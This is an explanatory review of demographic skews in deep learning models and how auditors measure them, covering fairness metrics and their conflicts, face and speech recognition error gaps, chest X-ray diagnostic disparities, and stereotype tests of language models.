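# Gender, race and other group skews in deep learning models: the evidence and the audit methods

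## Protected attributes, fairness measures and what an auditor can see

A deep learning model is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It passes an input, such as a photograph or a page of text, through many layers of simple arithmetic governed by numbers called weights. During training, software compares the model's output on each example with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Such models now read CVs, recognise faces, transcribe speech, interpret medical scans and write essays.

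Deep learning models can work better for some groups than for others, or produce different outcomes for them. A model may misidentify women more often than men, or recommend fewer applicants of one race than of another. A skew is any systematic difference of this kind between groups, regardless of its direction or whether anyone judges it unfair. An audit is a planned test of whether a model has a skew and how large it is.

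The groups that matter most are those defined by a protected attribute, a trait on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. For US employment law, the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability.

### Proxies, and where skews come from

Deleting the protected attribute from the input rarely removes a skew. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to "redundant encodings", meaning that other inputs already carry the same information. Such inputs are called proxies. A postcode or surname can indicate race, and ordinary words in a text can reveal the writer's gender, as Du, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness in Deep Learning*.

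Deep networks make the problem harder because they usually take raw text or images, which have no "sex" column to delete. Du and colleagues cite a network that could identify a patient's sex from an image of the retina, where even ophthalmologists see no cue. Deleting the protected attribute also prevents auditors from comparing groups, because they need to know who belongs to which.

Skews have several causes, which call for different remedies. One is unrepresentative data. In a widely used version of ImageNet, a photograph collection for training image models, women make up 41.62% of the images and people over 60 hardly appear. Adding pictures of older people would help with that gap. Another cause is biased labels, which more pictures would not correct. Human annotators bring their own prejudices, and many labels record an institution's past decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches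 to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a lender whose model turns down creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect past redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods. An auditor who scores such a model against the same biased labels will find nothing wrong.

The training objective can produce a skew even when the labels are accurate. Developers usually train a model to minimise its overall error, so a model that cannot fit every group at once will fit the largest. If nine people in ten belong to the majority, cutting the majority's error rate by one percentage point lowers the overall error as much as cutting the minority's by nine.

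Finally, developers may add tuning to correct a skew. In Ferrara's classification, they can reweight the data before training, add a fairness penalty during it, or adjust the model's outputs afterwards. All of these corrections deliberately shift the model's behaviour towards some group. A correction that is too strong, or that developers calibrate on one population and apply to another, can leave a skew in the opposite direction. So an auditor has no good reason to assume in advance which group a model disfavours.

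### Four ways to measure a difference

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to shortlist an applicant. The simplest measure needs only the decisions and each person's group:

selection ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Equal selection rates (a ratio of 1) are called demographic parity or statistical parity. In 1978, US agencies adopted a looser standard, the four-fifths rule, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

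A second family of measures looks at mistakes, and so requires knowing who was in fact qualified. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom the model selects, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people whom it rejects. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as equality on both:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

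P(selected | unqualified, group A) = P(selected | unqualified, group B)

Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, keeps only the first line: qualified people have the same chance whichever group they come from.

Precision turns the question around. It is the share of selected people who are qualified, also known as positive predictive value (PPV), and it is what an employer who relies on the shortlist cares about. Equal precision requires

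P(qualified | selected, group A) = P(qualified | selected, group B)

When a model gives a score rather than just a yes or no, the related condition is calibration, which means that among people with the same score, an equal share of each group turns out to be qualified.

All of these compare group averages, and averages can hide a good deal. An employer could meet demographic parity by picking the best applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used examples of this sort to argue for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Formally, for every two people x and y,

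D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible outcomes for x, D is the distance between two such sets, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. For a yes-or-no decision, with the most common choice of D, a d of 0.1 means that the two people's chances of selection may differ by at most ten percentage points.

The trouble is d. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) includes job experience in a hiring example, dividing the gap between two applicants by the largest gap in the dataset. If experience were all that mattered, applicants with six and eight years would be 0.1 apart in a pool whose largest gap was 20 years. But someone has to decide what else matters, and how much. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might set the measure, or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that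 it should be public. That is sensible, though it moves the moral argument into the choice of d and does not end it. (A related idea, counterfactual fairness, asks whether the decision would change if the same person belonged to another group.)

### A worked example

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified for a job. A model accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified people in both groups.

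| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 14 |
| Selected in total | 50 | 38 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |

The model shows no skew when judged by error rates, which are equal for women and men. But its selection ratio is 38/50 = 0.76, which is below four-fifths and puts women at a disadvantage. Its precision also differs between the groups. More than a third of the women it selects are unqualified, so an employer might complain that it is too lenient towards women. Depending on the measure, a reader of this table could reasonably report no skew, a skew against women or a skew in their favour.

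A perfectly accurate model would select the 50 qualified men and the 30 qualified women, for a ratio of 0.60, which is further from passing the four-fifths rule than the flawed model's ratio. This illustrates one of the main objections that Hardt and colleagues raise against demographic parity, which is that it can rule out the perfectly accurate predictor.

A gap can also arise by chance, especially in small samples. If a model's underlying selection rates were identical for two groups of 100 people, chance would produce a gap of 12 percentage points or more about 9% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, it would almost never do so. Ferrara argues that fixed thresholds therefore raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The problem grows as auditors look at subgroups of people who share several attributes. He proposes statistical tests that adapt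 to group size.

### Why the measures conflict

The clash in the table comes from the base rates, the 50% and 30% who are qualified, and no cleverer model would remove it. In a group with base rate p, the people the model rightly selects make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole, and those it wrongly selects a share (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio of wrong to right selections at (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together gives

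FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that if the share of qualified people (p) differs between two groups, the positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) cannot all be the same in both, unless the model makes no false selections or selects no qualified people.

In the example, correcting one disparity creates or widens another. If the employer insists on 80% precision for women while still accepting 80% of the qualified ones, the identity gives a false-positive rate of 8.6% for women, so the model selects six unqualified women instead of 14. An unqualified man is then more than twice as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman, and the selection ratio drops to 0.60. If the employer instead wants to select 50 women to match the 50 men, precision for women cannot exceed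 60%, because only 30 women are qualified.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is an ordinary statistical tool, not a deep network, but the arithmetic is the same for any classifier. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both were right, because 51% of black and 39% of white defendants in the data had reoffended, so a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

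Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for the truly positive members of both groups, and the same average score for the truly negative members. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately meet them only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as neural networks.

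Some of these fairness goals can still be met. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibrated scores but equal error rates only in the yes-or-no decisions based on them, which the theorem allows. By Chouldechova's identity, though, precision among those selected must still differ between groups. Another option is to use a different cut-off for each group. In a simulated example, again with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lowers one group's cut-off to 0.30, which brings its false-positive rate level with the other's at 26.9%. Two people with the same score can then receive different decisions because of their group.

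Which measure to give up depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, where the harm is missing someone. For detention, it suggests equal false-positive rates, because each false positive is a person locked up who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient's score needs calibrated scores.

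### Whether a difference is wrong

The formulas measure whether groups differ and by how much, not whether the difference is wrong. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Philosophers who write on these measures make the same distinction. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrongful on its face, which leaves open whether any particular gap is unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false-positive rates are not a measure of unfairness. It also notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups, so anyone who demands equal rates by race must also say how to treat sex.

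One broad view is that fairness means identical treatment, so a person's group should play no part in a decision, even if the same standard yields different results for different groups. Its defenders worry that demanding equal results pushes decision-makers to take race or sex into account, which anti-discrimination law set out to stop. The competing view is that fairness means comparable outcomes. Its defenders argue that a neutral standard can still exclude a group for no good reason, and that the exclusion is just as harmful when nobody intended it. This argument is particularly strong for models, because they have many proxies for group membership and no intentions that a court could examine.

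American law has drawn on both views. The second entered the law through the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), that decision made it unlawful to exclude minority candidates disproportionately, whatever the employer's intent. Congress later wrote the doctrine, known as disparate impact, into statute. The Uniform Guidelines never required equal outcomes as such, and an employer could keep a test that had an adverse impact by showing that it was valid for the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, applied the same approach to AI hiring tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023).

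The first view gained support in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent. The opinion does not amend the Act or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). National Law Review also reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding its part of the guidelines for November 2026, effective January 2027. Researchers still commonly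 use the four-fifths ratio as a benchmark.

Much of the disagreement depends on why the base rates differ. If only 30% of the women in the example count as qualified because biased supervisors marked them down, the label is wrong, and people who favor identical treatment have as much reason to object as anyone. If the gap is real but comes from unequal schooling, the two camps disagree. One holds that the employer should judge people as they are, and the other that the employer should not pass on an earlier injustice. An audit can sometimes help determine whether the labels are biased, but it cannot settle what the employer should do about a real gap.

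A model can treat groups unequally and still produce equal outcomes. Ferrara describes one that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two effects cancel and the selection rates match.

### What an auditor can see

The measures an auditor can compute depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or internal activity. The advantage is that the auditor controls the inputs, so they can change only the name on a CV, for example, and see whether the output changes. But the auditor's inputs may not resemble those the model receives in practice.

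Decision records, by contrast, show what happened to real applicants, but they cannot easily show why. The guidelines told employers to keep such records by sex, race and ethnic group. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests using only decisions, true outcomes and group membership cannot distinguish between some situations that most people would judge differently and that differ in how the variables depend on each other. If the records also include the applicants' other features, an auditor can check whether a gap remains among applicants with similar features, though this requires a judgement about which features are legitimate.

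An auditor with access to the weights can look for the attribute inside the network. Du and colleagues describe a two-step method that first tests whether the internal activity encodes a concept such as gender, then measures how far that concept moves the final prediction. This can expose a proxy that no one would spot in the input. However, the auditor still needs data on a real population to calculate its selection rate.

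Auditors face two gaps in the data, whatever kind of access they have. Organisations often do not record protected attributes, and in some settings the law does not allow them to. The true outcome is also frequently missing for the people whose outcomes an auditor most needs. An employer learns how the applicants it hired perform but almost never how the rejected ones would have done, so its records can yield a selection ratio but not a false-negative rate. Error rates are much easier to measure where someone already has the right answers for everybody, such as whose face is in a photograph or which words a speaker said.

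## Error rates compared across groups: faces, speech and medical images

To audit error rates, an auditor labels each example in a test set with the correct answer and the person's group, runs the model on every example, and calculates how often it errs for each group. The auditor then repeats the calculation for combinations of groups, because a model can do tolerably well on women overall and on older people overall but still do poorly on older women. This requires only black-box access to the model. Building the test set takes most of the effort, because existing collections often contain too few people from the groups being compared.

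### Gender classifiers

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, applied this design to three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as men or women. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark (IJB-A) and 86.2% of another (Adience), so the researchers tested the programs on a new set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use.

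*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites error rates as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Averaging across all women, or all darker-skinned people, would have made the problem look much smaller.

Raji and Buolamwini published a re-audit of the same vendors in 2019. The vendors had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). So the original gap was avoidable, and public results broken down by group seem to have prompted the companies to act. But a vendor that knows which benchmark auditors will use can tune its product to that benchmark, so a gap that closes on one set of photographs may remain on others.

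Auditors can look for remaining gaps by crossing demographic groups with the conditions of the photograph. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to classify gender in three public photo collections. For two of the collections, they estimated lighting from pixel brightness and image quality from sharpness, and graded each as low, medium or high. The third, CelebA, already had labels for features such as blur, eyeglasses and make-up. They calculated accuracy for every combination of demographic and contextual attributes that had enough photographs, and ranked the combinations from worst to best.

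| Network | Photo collection | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | FairFace | 92.78 | 71.74 | 21.04 |
| ResNet-50 | UTKFace | 92.34 | 65.91 | 26.43 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 98.94 | 91.43 | 7.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | FairFace | 93.04 | 71.43 | 21.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | UTKFace | 93.67 | 74.19 | 19.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | CelebA | 98.73 | 90.57 | 8.17 |

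Poor image quality alone explains only part of this drop. ResNet-50's accuracy on all low-quality FairFace photographs was 83.38%, about nine points below its overall accuracy, while its accuracy on the worst combination was 21 points below.

These gaps are probably somewhat inflated. An accuracy of 65.91% fits 29 correct answers out of 44, and the other worst-group figures also fit groups of a few dozen photographs. With 44 photographs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, and the worst of many small groups tends to have scored low partly by chance. A gap of 26 points is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but I would not rely on its exact size.

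Aslam and colleagues also retrained the networks with several standard corrections and repeated the audit. No correction worked in every case. Giving more weight to rare groups during training raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on UTKFace from 65.91% to 74.19%. Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the largest errors, cut the gap on UTKFace from 26.43 to 16.68 points, but nearly three points of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy. On FairFace, combining altered images with balanced sampling lowered worst-group accuracy to 68.57%. The networks were research models, so these figures do not show how today's commercial classifiers perform.

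### False matches and missed matches

Face recognition software, unlike gender classification software, compares two photographs, produces a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Its two kinds of error are false matches, which link photographs of two different people, and missed matches, which fail to link two photographs of the same person.

A single accuracy figure would hide who is harmed by each type of error. When someone unlocks a phone, a missed match means the owner has to try again, while a false match lets in a stranger. In a search of a large database, a missed match may benefit a criminal, while a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US as of March 2026.

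Missed matches and false matches also have different causes. *FRTE Demographics*, a results page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes many missed matches to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because the algorithm gives some groups higher similarity scores. This can happen when the training data has too few examples of a group.

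A single threshold can produce unequal errors even when the software separates true from false pairs equally well in both groups. Suppose that in group A, five pairs of photographs of different people score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and five pairs of the same person score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In group B, every score is 0.1 higher. At a threshold of 0.55, the software makes one false match in five for group A and two in five for group B. It misses one true match in five for group A and none for group B. A threshold of 0.65 for group B would remove the difference, but a face recognition system usually cannot adjust its threshold according to who is in the picture.

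In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government databases. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Among US-developed algorithms, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not show such a large difference between Asian and white faces. In searches of 1.6 million police mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false positives, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate.

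Overall accuracy has since improved a great deal. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), lead author of the 2019 study, compared algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 succeeded with strong scores. Yet he reported that false match rates still depend on demographics for most algorithms submitted to NIST's one-to-one test. For one 2023 algorithm at a fixed threshold, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

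Small rates like these matter because searches multiply them. If an algorithm compares a photograph with N people who are not the person shown, and each comparison has a false match rate FMR, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR (when N × FMR is small)

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. With 10,000 visitors a day and a false match rate of one in a million, the casino would get about five false alarms a day. This calculation does not apply to every system, because some search algorithms keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the database grows.

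The number of false alarms for a group also depends on how many of its members are in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) includes a search where East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms as East European women. But the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, so the software had more chances to falsely match an East Asian woman. Dividing by those numbers, as NIST suggests, reduces the gap to about 60 times per comparison. The same adjustment widens the gap for West African women from 19 times to about 50 times, because the database held only 10,675 of them. Another algorithm kept every group within three times the rate for East European women.

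NIST says some developers have addressed the differences since 2019, but leading algorithms still generally make errors at different rates across groups. The gaps in false matches are much larger than those in missed matches, and usually disadvantage women, Asian and African people, the old and the very young. Missed matches can follow another pattern. In a test of a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that Grother presented, men were generally easier to recognise than women, but the reverse was true of people enrolled as young teenagers. Ten years after enrolment, the algorithm missed 22.3% of the males in that group and 15.5% of the females.

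NIST recommends setting the threshold to limit false alarms in the worst-affected group. This protects that group but increases missed matches for everyone. In the separate task of estimating age from a face, gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, Biometric Update's report on NIST's May 2026 results.

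### Speech recognition

For speech, the right answer is a human transcript, and the usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues compared the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on interviews with black and white speakers. The average rate was 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, according to an extract in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

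Koenecke and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the two groups used different words. They compared identical phrases spoken by members of both groups and found an equally large gap, so they attributed the problem to the systems' acoustic models, which turn sound into speech units. This comparison controls well for wording, but it does not by itself rule out differences in recording quality. Grammar may also contribute. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites later work that links errors to features of African American English such as the habitual "be", as in "she be working", which means that she usually works.

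Newer speech systems still have gaps between groups. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* reviews tests of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech model. A 2024 study found Whisper more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones, and for native speakers than for non-native ones. A 2023 study found gaps for children at every model size. These studies made different comparisons, so they do not show whether the 16-point gap between black and white speakers has narrowed.

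Word error rate may also miss some differences between groups, because it counts a dropped "um" and a dropped "not" equally, although only the second reverses the meaning. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) compared it with measures that take meaning into account, and two of them exposed biases and disagreements between models that word error rate did not show. A system could therefore have equal word error rates across groups and still distort the meaning of one group's speech more often.

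### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray model scores an image for findings such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and many models also have a "No Finding" label. A model underdiagnoses a patient when it gives this label to someone who has a finding. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2021 that this happened more often to patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes.

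Other researchers questioned what caused the gaps, and *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reviews their replies. Bernhardt and colleagues pointed to differences between groups in how common disease is and how reliable the labels are. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to account for differences in age, race and disease prevalence, which reduced some of the gaps. Lotter reduced a racial gap by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

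Lotfinia and colleagues then tested whether the models were worse at recognising disease in some groups or whether, as in the face example, a shared threshold suited some groups better than others. They measured recognition with the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. This measure does not depend on any threshold. They compared 133 models on 702,206 images. They tested 117 of these models, which read chest X-rays, at two hospitals with records of race.

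None of the 117 models showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. The false-positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. At the other hospital it differed significantly in 54 models, with a median gap of six. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease.

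Racial gaps in error rates persist in models built on current image networks, but much of the problem seems to come from the choice of threshold. If so, hospitals could narrow the gaps by changing thresholds, without retraining the model. This is not a complete answer, because a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, particularly in small groups. Also, if the scores are well calibrated and a disease is more common in one group, separate thresholds would mean treating patients with the same risk differently.

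The evidence on sex and age is less consistent. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that one network performed better on male patients in all three datasets studied, but Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant sex difference in AUROC in only one dataset. The 2025 study also found poorer results for younger and older patients. In one dataset, the network detected 92% of positive cases among people over 65 but correctly cleared only 10% of negative ones, so an auditor who checked only for missed disease would have rated it excellent for that group.

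### Reading race from an X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images. Askari and Golnari (2026) note in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that clinicians cannot do this, and the signal is hard to locate in the image. The finding raised the worry that diagnostic models use race as a shortcut. For example, if a disease were more common in one group's training images, a model might raise or lower a patient's score because of race and rely less on the appearance of the lungs.

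A network can contain information about race without using it for a diagnosis, so the ability to predict race from a network does not show that the network uses race as a shortcut. A better test is to change the information and see whether the errors change. Askari and Golnari did this with three image networks, which each turn an X-ray into a list of several hundred numbers. They used LEACE to remove the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could extract from those numbers. They then trained diagnostic models on the altered numbers and compared error rates.

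Erasure reduced the age-related gaps in underdiagnosis. This suggests that the original models were using information tied to age, though some of it may have been medically relevant, since age affects both the body and the risk of disease. The result does not show that the models also used information tied to race. LEACE leaves in place any information that only a nonlinear classifier could detect.

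Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest that a learned racial shortcut does not fully explain the racial gap in false positives. The gap appeared even when they used an image network with random weights, which had learned nothing about race or disease. It also remained with networks they trained on racially balanced data. The simple classifier that used the random network's output could still have picked up racial information from it, so this does not rule out a shortcut. Whatever the cause, a correction that works at one hospital may fail at another.

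### Group labels, small samples and causes

All these comparisons depend on group labels, which can be crude or disputed. NIST has no detailed ethnicity data for its search test, so it uses country of birth instead and selects countries with little recent migration from other continents. For one of their hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues used the race that appeared most often in a patient's admission records. More basically, an audit of gender classifiers would miss errors on non-binary people if it sorted everyone into men and women. *Fairness through Feedback* cites a 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, in which commercial services correctly classified at least 95% of people who labelled their photographs "#woman". The services did worse on transgender people and could not correctly classify non-binary people, for whom they had no category.

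Even large datasets can have too few examples from some groups to measure error rates reliably. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examines rare findings in chest X-rays, and one of its test sets has only three to 19 positive cases per finding. With three cases, the measured miss rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and dividing the patients by sex or age leaves even fewer cases in each group. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a model to estimate skin tones in several popular face datasets. None had a significant share of the five darkest tones on a ten-point scale, not even those designed for fairness tests.

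Biased labels are a minor problem for face recognition, because a person's identity is usually on record. Medical labels are less reliable. Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, count a finding as absent if the label does not mention it, so if doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, some sick people in that group will be counted as healthy.

A gap in error rates is not enough to identify its cause. All 552 Hispanic test patients in Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray data came from one hospital, while most of the Asian patients came from the other. Pooling the two hospitals could make a difference in equipment or record-keeping look like a difference between races, so they analysed each hospital separately. NIST's 2019 study did not investigate causes. Some Asian-developed algorithms had better results on Asian faces, which is consistent with the idea that more diverse training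 data would help, but the developers may also have differed in other ways.

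## Stereotypes in free-running text and generated images

An auditor can test for stereotypes in a language model's stories or an image generator's pictures of "a nurse" by running the model many times and tallying how the outputs describe or show each group. There is usually no correct output, so the auditor cannot calculate an error rate.

Such counts can reveal a stereotype, but they do not by themselves show that a model treats any individual worse. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) distinguishes representational harm, such as making women in a profession invisible, from allocational harm, such as ranking a woman's job application lower. A model that causes representational harm may also cause allocational harm if an employer uses it to sort CVs, but an auditor has to test for that separately.

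### Filling in a blank

Template probing, which grew out of tests on word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model), gives the model a sentence with a gap, such as "____ is a nurse". The auditor reads off the probability of each pronoun and calculates

score = P(he) − P(she)

If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.10 and "she" 0.60, the score is −0.50, which leans female. If "____ works as a nurse" scores −0.40, the average for nurses over the two sentences is −0.45.

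This score shrinks when the model assigns more probability to other words in the gap. If "he" had a probability of 0.01 and "she" 0.06, the score would be only −0.05, although "she" would still be six times as likely. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) avoids this by adding up the probabilities of a list of male words and a list of female words, then rescaling the two totals so that they sum to one. Both versions of the nurse example are then 14% male and 86% female.

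A model may also favour "he" whatever the occupation. To correct for this, *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) divides the ratio of "he" to "she" by the same ratio for a sentence with the occupation blanked out. Suppose "he" is three times as likely as "she" with the occupation blanked out, and twice as likely for an accountant. The uncorrected ratio leans male, but the word "accountant" moved the model towards "she". The corrected ratio isolates the effect of the occupation, while the uncorrected one is closer to what a user would see.

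Bartl and colleagues applied a logarithmic version of this correction to BERT, a language model from 2018. They combined five sentence templates with 60 occupations and 18 terms for people, such as "my mother". A positive score means naming the occupation made the term more likely.

In occupations where most US workers are women, female terms had an average score of 0.50 and male terms −0.68. In mostly male occupations, the averages were −0.83 for female terms and 0.16 for male terms. Female terms also scored lower in occupations with about equal numbers of men and women (−0.35, against 0.05 for male terms), so the makeup of the workforce does not fully explain BERT's scores. After further training on text with the genders swapped, female terms scored slightly higher than male terms in these balanced occupations (0.20 against 0.07).

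The same method failed in German. Female terms scored about 2.1 and male terms about 1.4 in all three groups of occupations, probably because German job titles usually reveal the worker's gender.

Researchers have since extracted if-then rules from pronoun templates and used software to search for revealing prompts.

### Resolving and translating pronouns

WinoBias and Winogender, two test sets from 2018, test whether stereotypes mislead a model about who a pronoun refers to. In "The plumber sent the secretary a bill after she had fixed the sink", "she" is the plumber. WinoBias compares a model's accuracy on sentences like this, which go against a stereotype, with its accuracy on sentences that fit one. Winogender changes only the pronoun and checks whether the model's answer changes.

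*WinoPron* (2024), a revision of Winogender, found that the research model SpanBERT-large linked "she" to hairdressers too often and to accountants and plumbers too rarely. It linked "he" to receptionists and secretaries too rarely.

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested four language models from that year on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, which could refer to either a doctor or a nurse, for example. On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was female, and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was male. Since either reading is possible, the test measures a model's default guess rather than its mistakes.

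Auditors can also test translation programs for stereotypes. Turkish "o" and Finnish "hän" can each mean "he" or "she", so a program that translates "o bir hemşire" (he or she is a nurse) into English has to pick one, offer both versions or write "they". The auditor translates the same sentence for many occupations and counts the pronouns. Neither "he" nor "she" is an error in a single translation, but a program that makes every nurse "she" and every engineer "he" is relying on a stereotype. The auditor should also count the translations that offer both versions or use "they", because leaving them out would make a program that rarely picks a gender look as skewed as one that always does.

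### Models that pass direct questions

Developers now train language models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, so asking them direct questions often reveals little prejudice. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for OpenAI's GPT-4. When questions invited a stereotype but lacked the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it did not have enough information.

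They then used an indirect test, based on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair groups with words. The prompt gives the model two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and tells it to write one of the two labels beside each word. The score is

score = share of A's words that fit the stereotype of A + share of B's words that fit the stereotype of B − 1

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means every pairing goes against it. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another answer, it wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

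Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes, using 33,600 prompts. They found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21, all except those for Asian and Hispanic names. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. The models leaned towards positive associations with gay people, so the skew did not always disfavour the minority.

The word test forces a choice with no right answer, so a model might follow a familiar pattern there and still give sensible advice. To check, Bai and colleagues also asked for decisions. In one prompt, the model wrote profiles of a couple, Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The decisions were skewed for 19 of the 21 topics, though less strongly than the word pairings.

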